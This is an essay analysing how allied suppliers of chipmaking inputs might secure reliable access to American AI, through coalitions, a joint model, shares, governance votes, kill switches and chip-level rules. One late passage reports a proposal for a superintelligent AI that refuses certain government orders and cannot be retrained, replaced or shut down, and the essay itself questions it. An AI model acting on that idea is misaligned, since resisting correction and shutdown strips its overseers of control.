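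A coalition helps suppliers of essential inputs by making their threats more credible. Members could compensate the Netherlands for American tariffs, and punishing several allies would hurt the United States more than punishing one. The leader would therefore expect to lose more by refusing, although a coalition does little to improve any member's outside option. A coalition would also help members withstand retaliation, which is the last of Dylan's three conditions for leverage.

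Ward-Jackson acknowledges that the United States might get the members to leave one by one. They already have different interests in the MATCH Act, and the United States could offer any of them a private exemption in return for leaving. If every input is essential, one departure does not give the United States everything it needs. Japan, for example, could not supply the missing EUV machines. But the remaining members would then face retaliation with less help.

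Pax Silica might also hinder a coalition of allies. The August 2026 letter about choosing between American and Chinese initiatives was a draft, according to Brookings, and Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it. But the draft rules out "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones and never names China, so officials could apply it to such a coalition.

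Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that pooling works best when states face common threats, trust each other and can enforce collective discipline. The four suppliers fit this description poorly. The Netherlands worries mainly about Russia, South Korea about North Korea, and Taiwan about China, while Japan and South Korea have recently had trade disputes.

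Ward-Jackson's best argument is that a coalition to build a joint AI model could fall apart in the same way, after its members had spent hundreds of billions of dollars. The chokepoints already exist, so allies could find out fairly cheaply whether they can act together.

### Building a joint frontier model

According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, mid-sized economies that adopt American or Chinese AI become dependent on a supplier that can exploit them, while those that hold back may fall behind economically and militarily. The paper proposes that these economies develop advanced AI together.

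Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, and he presents the individual items as informed guesses. He wrote the essay in June 2026, just after the United States cut off Claude Fable 5.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia processors, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to reduce domestic opposition, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
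| About 3,000 staff, many of them from American AI companies | 65 |
| Buying existing AI firms or their teams | 25 |
| Rented and repurposed computers for the first phase | 25 |
| Power supply and grid improvements | 13 |
| American AI agents to write code early on | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. By comparison, Brookings reports that five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Leicht warns against that comparison because those companies also serve billions of users, while the project could focus on research at first. Still, the sum far exceeds current European plans. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, backed by at most €10 billion of public money.

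The proposal seems to reverse Leicht's earlier advice. In 2025 Leicht told middle powers not to enter a race they could not win. He advised them instead to buy AI, strengthen the industries that AI progress would depend on, and bargain early, because the terms would get worse. His *Import Imperatives* likewise warned against building frontier models at all costs and favoured import deals with several suppliers, backed by less advanced domestic models.

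Leicht's advice has changed less than it appears. In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that he still preferred to combine American models with allied industry. He thinks a joint model makes sense only if the best AI gives its owners a decisive advantage and the United States is too unreliable to provide that AI. He would switch to backing a joint model if Washington blocked his preferred arrangement and governments showed real interest in the idea.

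The two strategies also use chokepoints differently. In 2025 Leicht wanted allies to exchange their contributions for access to American AI. In the joint project, they would use the same contributions to deter Washington from blocking the sale of Nvidia chips. If Washington blocked it anyway, the members would restrict supplies of EUV machines and materials, and of memory too if South Korea had joined. Those restrictions would hurt Nvidia, so Leicht expects it to lobby for the project. He calls this arrangement a "coercion shield".

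The project's greatest weakness is that it needs American chips and coding agents at the start, before it has its own replacements. Leicht also expects only the EU, Canada and Australia to join at first. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea value their relations with Washington too much to join, and he considers Taiwan's membership even less realistic. The Netherlands would then be the only one of the four allied suppliers to take part, so the shield would depend largely on ASML. It might work if American officials doubted that the project would succeed and saw no reason to stop it.

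A working frontier model would improve the project members' outside option more than any other proposal here, because they would no longer need American permission to use advanced AI. Until the model works, they would be using their leverage to support a risky investment. Leicht suggests that members contribute money they cannot withdraw, which would discourage them from leaving. A coalition that only pools chokepoints lacks this deterrent because each government keeps control of its own exports.

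Leicht expects governments to reject the plan, and he told 80,000 Hours that each six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to its cost. He rejects the cheaper option of building a model that stays a few months behind the best. He argues that its developers would have nothing to copy if Washington restricted access to the best models, and that otherwise allies could buy American ones.

This seems too absolute, because access can also be interrupted briefly. During the nearly three-week suspension of Fable 5, a slightly weaker model under allied control would have been a useful fallback. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a larger version of this fallback, a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware. It would require a coalition to agree on common standards for buying and using AI, which is politically easier than agreeing to stop exports.

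### Factories, energy and robots

Davidson advises middle powers to build factories, robots, solar panels, batteries and chips, because cheaper intelligence makes the things needed to put it to use more valuable. An AI system can design a better battery, but somebody still needs a factory to make it.

Leicht made a strategic version of the argument in 2025. He described AI as multiplying a country's industrial capacity, so an ally can contribute by adding to the capacity being multiplied. Suppose the United States has an industrial capacity of 100, its allies have 100 and China has 200. To match China's output, the United States would need AI twice as effective as China's if it worked alone, but only equally effective AI if it worked with its allies. The United States would therefore lose more by abandoning allies that add industrial capacity than by abandoning allies that don't.

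A factory ready for advanced AI needs sensors, production lines that are easy to change, and workers who can carry out the AI's suggestions. Leicht thinks such factories could be almost as hard to build as the AI itself. He advises governments to screen foreign takeovers, because owners who underestimate the factories' future value might sell them cheaply to American investors.

The main objection is that a factory is also a sunk investment. Reed (2026) notes in his summary of an interview with Leicht that the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to rebuild the same industries at home. If a Korean robot plant runs only with one American company's AI, its owner faces the same hold-up risk as a memory maker with one customer. The owner has a much better outside option if the plant can switch between AI systems and sell its robots in many countries.

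Control over factory data may determine how long allies keep their advantage. Leicht wants plants to send detailed data to American AI developers, since fast feedback makes the plants attractive partners. But those developers could use the same data to learn how to run a rival plant in the United States. Brookings suggests training shared models without moving the raw data out of the factory. This protects some of the owner's knowledge, although a model trained on the data may still learn much of what gives the factory its edge over competitors.

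China also competes in robotics. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. Brookings therefore advises middle powers to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care who controls the equipment. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is developing AI for robots and factories, fits this approach. But it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the United States could still restrict its access to essential hardware.

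### Accepting dependence and staying useful

Many allied governments may prefer to commit to the United States. Chatham House considers this a rational choice for states with serious security threats or limited technical capacity. They get advanced AI quickly without paying to develop it. Chatham House recommends that they put the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending access, and keep enough expertise at home to switch strategies later.

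*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Davidson gives a reason this could be profitable. The inventors of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small fraction of the value they create, and competition between AI companies could hold prices down. Much of the gain would then go to owners of factories, expertise and trusted brands, most of whom are outside the United States.

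Such bargains are hard to judge, and analysts disagree about the one the United Arab Emirates made. Chatham House thinks the country used its money, energy and location to win substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the country had been in no position to ask for much, because American officials were already divided over whether to let it have the chips. The four chip suppliers are in a stronger position because the United States needs something that only a few of its partners can provide.

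Wider adoption also makes a cut-off more damaging. It might, for example, cost American companies 5 in lost sales and the ally 50 in disruption. Refusing a deal would then cost the leader slightly more than before, but the ally would be much worse off without one.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* contains the harshest criticism of aligning with a superpower, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". They assume that AI eventually gives one superpower overwhelming military power. The wager succeeds only if the ally's patron develops this AI first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rivals, and then chooses to respect the ally's sovereignty. The ally would have no recourse if the patron chose otherwise. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the wager would succeed about 24% of the time.

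Part of that risk has little to do with alignment, since a war between superpowers or a loss of control over AI would also harm a country that had stayed neutral or built its own model. Aligning with a superpower adds the danger of backing the losing side, or of relying on a winner that no longer needs its allies. The argument is also weaker if AI progress is less extreme, because the leader would still need allied factories and bases. Even then, Amadori and colleagues warn that middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if foreign AI companies automated much of their economies.

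### Whether threats speed up replacement

A threat to withhold an input gives the buyer a reason to find another source. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers, according to the Bennett School (2026). This worked better for some products than others, and Korean chipmakers still relied heavily on Japan for the most advanced photoresists.

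Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, conclude that allies should keep their leverage as a deterrent and avoid using it routinely. This is sound advice for an ally that wants to protect what it has, but less helpful to one that wants something new, such as guaranteed AI access, because it will not win a concession if it never uses its leverage to demand one.

Suppose an ally's position earns it 10 a year and the leader would take ten years to replace it. If a threat shortened this to seven years, the ally would lose 30, so even if the leader didn't retaliate, the threat would be worth making only if the ally expected to gain more than 30 from it. If replacement were three years away and a threat shortened it to two, the ally would lose only 10. An ally therefore loses less by making a threat as replacement approaches, but the threat also frightens the leader less.

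American companies are already trying to compete with ASML, even though the Dutch government has never cut off American customers. When an ally considers how a threat to cut off supply would affect its risk of being replaced, it should therefore count only how much the threat would speed up replacement. The effect might be considerable for ASML, because American efforts to replace its machines are still small. It would probably be smaller for TSMC, since the United States is already spending heavily on chip factories.

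### Whether governments can direct private firms

An allied government can usually stop its firms from exporting by refusing them a licence, but making them sell to China is much harder. The Netherlands could lift its own controls, but ASML would still have to obey American rules or risk losing the parts it needs. Withholding inputs from the United States is therefore more practical than redirecting them to China, as Davidson proposes, though it improves the ally's outside option less.

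Companies would resist both. Sim and colleagues think that losing one of its few major markets could cause ASML to collapse. That seems too pessimistic while customers want more machines than ASML can build, though losing American parts could cause a collapse. ASML also improves its machines by working closely with leading chipmakers, so a stoppage might damage its technology as well as its sales. Ward-Jackson adds in *The Limits of Leverage* that founders may avoid countries where the state might use their companies to coerce other countries.

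Large firms have leverage over their own governments too. In 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven after ASML said it might expand abroad. Washington can also approach ASML directly. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every machine it had installed.

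*Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Era of Great Power Competition* takes a more favourable view of Dutch policy, crediting the government with a "whole-of-nation approach" and stressing the value of ASML's technical knowledge. But in those negotiations the government and the company both wanted to preserve sales. A threat to stop deliveries would set them against each other, unless the government promised in advance to cover ASML's losses. ASML's revenue is so large that a long stoppage would be expensive for the Netherlands to insure without help from the rest of the EU.

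## Proposals for binding the leader to its promises

Allies could pursue most of those strategies without American consent. They could also ask the United States to give up some of its freedom to break promises, and it might have good reason to agree. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI makes the leader self-sufficient before the supplier in the running example earns back the 40 its plant costs. The supplier expects to receive only 30 (a 60% chance of 50), so it doesn't build. The leader loses a 60% chance of gaining 50 from the plant, worth 30. It could cover the supplier's shortfall of 10 and still expect to be 20 better off, but the supplier would build only if it believed the leader would pay.

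Medieval rulers may have solved a similar problem by strengthening the people they might cheat. The reading notes *Greif, Milgrom, and Weingast* summarise three economists' theory that rulers encouraged merchant guilds because organised merchants made a ruler's promise of security believable. The notes treat the increase in trade after guilds formed as evidence that guilds were more than cartels. This evidence is not conclusive, since guilds may have formed where trade was about to grow anyway.

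Distrust also leads allies to hedge. In *What happens if America shuts off your AI?*, Taylor argues that the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models set a precedent even though Washington lifted them. Such interruptions strengthen Leicht's case for a joint frontier model, and countries with their own model would buy less American AI.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and deny advanced chips to countries that refuse to join. These benefits would compensate members for the costs of regulation and export controls. O'Keefe thinks allies may also want formal procedures to restrain stronger members from acting alone, which the Dutch would have welcomed in the dispute over ASML.

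Chip suppliers might not receive much under this plan, however. O'Keefe would direct the benefits mainly to countries that would otherwise gain little from AI, so the Netherlands or South Korea might have to contribute. He also wants benefits that a country would lose if it broke the agreement, but Washington could usually withdraw such benefits from an ally that had complied too. Allies want benefits they can keep even if the United States breaks the agreement.

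*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a closer partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. The United States would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would gain access to its allies' chips, researchers and electricity. Belfield thinks adversaries might also fear a joint project less, because an American president could not easily use it to secretly prepare a surprise attack.

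### Shifts in power and intentions

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme form of the commitment problem. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to destroy their sovereignty. An adversary that was not convinced might attack first.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to binding the United States to its promises. In the "power shift" problem, a penalty that matters to the United States today becomes trivial once AI has made the country far richer and less reliant on others. In the "type shift" problem, the government's aims change because new people take office or because great power changes the people already there.

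In the running example, if the leader promises to pay the supplier only after becoming self-sufficient, there is a 40% chance that the payment will fall due. A promise of 25 therefore makes up the missing 10 on average, provided the leader is certain to keep it. If the supplier thinks the chance that the leader will keep its word is only 50%, it needs a promise of 50, and if it thinks the chance is 25%, it needs 100. But a larger promise is more tempting to break, so raising the offer may not help.

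A sacrifice made beforehand doesn't show that a leader will keep its promise. A leader that intends to keep a promise of 25 expects to gain 20 from the plant, while one that intends to break it expects to gain 30. The dishonest leader would therefore make any sacrifice that the honest one would make to get the plant built. Patell and Guest use this argument against sacrifices that a state bears whatever it does later. It also applies to the controls that Washington placed on its own toolmakers in 2022, which one official called a down payment. The controls were a real sacrifice, but they are weak evidence about whether a later government will share AI.

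Penalties that the leader suffers only if it breaks its promise are more useful. They include damage to its reputation and the loss of assets it has deposited with someone else. In the example, even a selfish leader would keep a promise of 25 if the penalty for breaking it were above 25.

Reassuring allies is easier in some ways than reassuring adversaries. The United States would gain far less by withholding a model from Japan than by dominating a rival great power, and it earns money by selling access, so a smaller penalty might be enough to make it keep its promises. It would probably still want Japanese bases after it had stopped needing Japanese materials. A promise to a chip company also needs to last only until the company has recovered its costs.

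On the other hand, Japan would not start a war over access to AI, so the United States has less reason to reassure it. Allies also want continued access to AI as well as restraint. The United States could fully respect Dutch sovereignty and still stop selling models to the Netherlands.

Changes in American intentions may be the larger problem for allies, because the benefits they are promised would arrive over several presidencies. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could make American restraint more believable by tightening its control over the use of force. The equivalent for allies would be a law that guaranteed named countries access and required notice before any suspension. The law would outlast the president who signed it, but a later Congress could repeal it, and it would almost certainly contain an exception for national security.

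### Payment before delivery

An advance payment is hard for the leader to take back, and the supplier keeps it even if AI makes the plant worthless. Memory makers already get some of this protection from their customers' deposits. Belfield proposes that the joint project commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before they exist. This would reassure a supplier about demand, but the buyer could still break the commitment, so only the part paid in advance is safe.

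Deposits go to companies, so an allied government needs an advance of its own. In return for restricting exports to China, it might ask for a stock of AI processors for public data centres or a model it can run itself.

If the leader won't provide everything it promised upfront, the two sides can deliver in stages. An ally could release each quarter's lithography machines after receiving AI access for the previous quarter, so neither side would risk more than one quarter's deliveries. But the arrangement ends when the leader no longer wants the next machine, and hospitals in the allied state that still depend on the model could then lose access to it.

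Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes another weakness of short agreements. Whichever side is stronger when the terms expire will get a better deal next time, so both may race to improve their positions before then.

The same essay explains why some agreements are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each values every hundredfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100, so both would much prefer to agree on 5,000 each. Once one of them knows it will win, it has no selfish reason to share.

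An allied supplier similarly loses its opportunity as the leader grows more confident of becoming self-sufficient. The leader would give at most 30 to get the plant built if it sees a 40% chance of self-sufficiency, 20 if it sees a 60% chance, and nothing once it is certain.

### Shares in AI companies

An ally could also accept shares in the AI companies that might make its chips unnecessary. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people can, sell shares to investors around the world. Foreign governments could buy them too, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom suggests that the United States could offer shares with extra votes to countries that cooperate on export controls. The Netherlands would then get something directly in return for the sales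 to China it has given up.

These shares should be worth most if AI makes the leader self-sufficient, which is the outcome chip suppliers have most reason to fear. Suppose shares that cost 10 today will be worth 25 in that case and nothing otherwise. The table shows the supplier's profit after it has sunk 40 in the plant.

| | Leader still needs the plant (60%) | Leader is self-sufficient (40%) | Average |
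| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shares | 10 | −40 | −10 |
| Shares bought for 10 | 0 | −25 | −10 |
| Shares received free | 10 | −15 | 0 |

Buying the shares reduces the supplier's worst loss but leaves it 10 short on average. The leader contributes only if the supplier gets the shares free or at a discount. An allied government might still want to buy some at full price, because they would give the country a claim on AI profits after its chip income stopped.

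Washington could reduce the value of foreign-held shares in AI companies. Bostrom mentions nationalisation, special taxes and forcing foreign shareholders to sell, and expects the temptation to take such steps to grow if the companies make enormous profits. He suggests making seizure harder with treaties, foreign holding companies and data centres in several countries. He also hopes that influential investors, in the United States and elsewhere, would defend the shares because they own some themselves. Their support should help more against a tax on all shareholders than against a tax on foreigners alone.

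Shares in American AI companies bring an ally income but don't guarantee it access to their models. The American government could still forbid a company to sell its best model abroad, even if its foreign shareholders objected. If competition kept AI prices low, the profits would be small, and the ally would have done better to secure access instead.

### Votes in a joint project

A joint project could give allies a formal say in who uses its models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches one based on Intelsat. The United States would own 52%, and eight other founders would own a combined 15%: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the project's rules. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

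The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing its basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a major decision. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need only one more founder to join them, perhaps Germany, which makes mirrors that ASML needs. But the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement, so the United States could outvote the other eight founders if enough of the remaining shareholders sided with it.

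A veto can block a change, but it cannot make the project release a model to South Korea, because the United States could veto the release. Allies would be safer if the treaty gave them access from the start, so that removing it required a major decision. The draft gives members a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips, but the project would choose which models to open to outside users.

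Taiwan would not be a founder, because Forethought hopes that leaving it out would make China more likely to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the processors, would therefore have to buy its votes later.

The proposed treaty is also temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. A similar provision helped Intelsat's members because the United States still needed their telephone traffic when the talks began. After AGI, the United States might need very little from its allies, so they should try to make the first set of terms permanent.

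Belfield expects allies to have less power than this. The United States would consult them but make the decisions itself, and the project's computers would be on American soil. A dissatisfied ally could withdraw, but this would give it leverage only while the United States needed its contribution.

One of Belfield's models is the F-35 programme, in which partners' access depended partly on how much they paid. Paying did not guarantee access, however, as the United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 after it bought a Russian air-defence system. Belfield also notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, but that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

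### Data centres on allied soil

Hosting some of the computers would strengthen allies' position. The Forethought proposal would place half of the project's computing power outside the United States. American companies may want to build abroad anyway. The Carnegie Endowment reports that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain projects at home.

A country that hosts a data centre may control little of it. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites reports that G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, would receive one-fifth of the 500,000 chips the country could import each year, and American companies operating there would get the rest. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes such projects as a way for the United States to tie its partners to American technology. Hosting a data centre can therefore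 make an ally more dependent on the United States.

Bostrom notes that a host government could seize the data center as a last resort if Washington broke its promises. This would give the host chips, but not necessarily an AI model to run on them, since the owner could encrypt the model or delete it remotely. The host would also get no more repairs or replacements from American suppliers.

Belfield suggests that licensed organisations in each participating country could hold a copy of the trained model. The US government could not then end an ally's access by switching off a server in the United States, although it could withhold the next version.

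Patell and Guest suggest that chips abroad could also serve as a deposit. The United States would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States would still have the use of them, whereas a cash deposit must eventually go back to its owner, who can then cheat.

However, the deposit would have to grow with the leader's total computing power. If half of that power is abroad and new construction at home makes the total grow 2.5-fold a year, the foreign share falls to 20% after one year and 8% after two. A treaty that fixed the foreign share, as Forethought's does, would protect allies much better than one that fixed the number of chips abroad.

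### Hostages and kill switches

Economists call a deposit of this kind a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observes that credible commitments and credible threats both tend to involve irreversible, specialised investments. Partners exchange commitments to protect a relationship, while one side makes a threat to gain an advantage over the other. A hostage can discourage a partner from cheating and compensate the victim if the partner cheats anyway. It works best as a deterrent if it is valuable to the giver and useless to the holder, who might otherwise invent an excuse to keep it.

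The version of Davidson's chips-for-access plan in Forethought's newsletter would also give allies kill switches on American data centres. If the United States withdrew access, allies could destroy the data centres but not use them. Davidson credits the AI Futures Project with the idea and thinks governments would consider it only once they recognised how much was at stake.

The threat would not have to be certain. If the leader would save 25 by withholding access and lose 200 if its data centres stopped, it would keep its promise as long as it saw more than a 12.5% chance that the allies would act. The switches could also remain effective after the United States stopped depending on allied chips, because they could shut down computers it already has.

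If any one ally could shut down American AI, it could demand new concessions every year, and the United States would face a hold-up problem of its own. Bostrom suggests dividing this power among several countries. Data centres would keep running only while they received signed messages from enough of those countries, so that, for example, two-thirds would have to withhold their messages to cause a shutdown. With four suppliers, three would have to act together, and the United States could protect itself by staying on good terms with two of them.

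The greatest danger is escalation, because the United States might treat a shutdown as an act of war, especially if its armed forces relied on the same data centres. If it expected a shutdown, it might remove the switches by force or build new data centres without them. A shutdown would also disable AI that the allies' own hospitals and companies used, and it would help China catch up. The allies might therefore well decide not to act, and American officials would know this.

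The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a breach. An ally with a kill switch, for example, would have had to decide within days whether the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 was a broken promise or a precaution.

An automatic penalty would remove some of the doubt about whether allies would act, but it would make mistakes more dangerous. Patell and Guest compare the idea to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a formal complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Sanctions are easier to reverse than the destruction of a data centre. A switch that slowed American computers for a week, and longer if the dispute continued, would be less frightening than one that destroyed them, and probably more believable.

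### Rules built into chips and AI systems

Some researchers want to build such agreements into the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a secure processor that checks what the chips are doing. The processor could require a licence that other countries regularly renew, which would give each group of countries a veto over the others' computing. It could also block a new model from running until the developer had shared it, though Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to arrange without a trusted third party.

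The same hardware would make sharing safer for the leader. A foreign government could run an American model privately on sealed chips, and the United States could not take it back, but the government could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. This would overcome much of the leader's usual objection to giving allies their own model, though they would still depend on the leader for newer versions.

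No country could rewrite the chips' rules alone, because an update would need signatures from most or all participants. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave the arrangement by producing unrestricted ones. They suggest spreading the supply chain across countries so that none could do this. Hardware rules would therefore bind the United States most firmly while it still needed foreign suppliers. If it became self-sufficient, the rules would give allies some warning but might not protect them for long. The technology could also take several years to develop.

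A more speculative proposal is to design the AI itself to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest suggest writing this principle into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave. The principle would have some value as a public commitment, but developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably, and Washington could have a model retrained to disregard it.

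Davidson wants to go further and have superintelligent AI refuse to help the United States crush its allies. He writes that this would be binding only if Americans could not retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its computers. That would give a machine permanent military and political power, which he accepts could seem insane to Americans. Allies would also find the arrangement hard to verify, because they would need to know whether the AI would win against everyone trying to disable it, and inspecting its training could not establish that.

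Even an AI that reliably protected Dutch sovereignty would not have to share technology with the Netherlands. Davidson suggests that developers could also train it to keep access equal. Aarne and Petrie expect the leader to prefer promising only not to threaten others, while countries that are behind would want shared technology or limits on the leader's advantage. Aarne and Petrie think these countries may push for such terms early, while they still have economic and military leverage.

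### Which devices pay the supplier in time

The proposals differ most in how much reaches an ally before the leader becomes self-sufficient.

| Device | What the supplier or its government has by then | What still depends on the leader afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance payment | Cash or processors | Nothing |
| Staged delivery | Payment for completed stages | Orders and access for later stages |
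| Free shares | Shares it can sell | Freedom from seizure or special taxes |
| Votes in a joint project | A veto over some decisions | Obedience to the votes, and access to new models |
| Data centre on allied soil | Taxes and jobs, and perhaps a copy of a model | Repairs, new chips and new models |
| Kill switches | A threat | Access, for as long as the threat is believable |
| Rules built into chips | Any model already shared | Use of restricted chips, and access to new models |
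| AI that respects sovereignty | Nothing | Restraint |

Cash, payment for completed stages and shares the supplier can sell could all help it recover its 40 in time. The other devices mostly make later promises more believable by making them harder or more expensive to break.

The two kinds can work together. The supplier in the example is still 10 short and could accept part of that as an advance and the rest as a promise. Suppose the leader would lose a fixed amount by breaking the promise, through a damaged reputation, a lost deposit or a disabled data centre. It will then keep the promise only if the amount promised is no larger than that loss.

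| Cost to the leader of breaking its promise | Largest promise it would keep | Value of that promise to the supplier | Advance the supplier needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If AI makes the leader care less about its reputation, the supplier needs more of its money in advance. An honest leader should not mind, because it pays 10 on average in every row. Only a leader that expects to break its word saves money by paying later. An American administration might have innocent reasons to prefer a promise, such as difficulty getting money from Congress, but an ally that is offered only promises should ask for at least a small advance.
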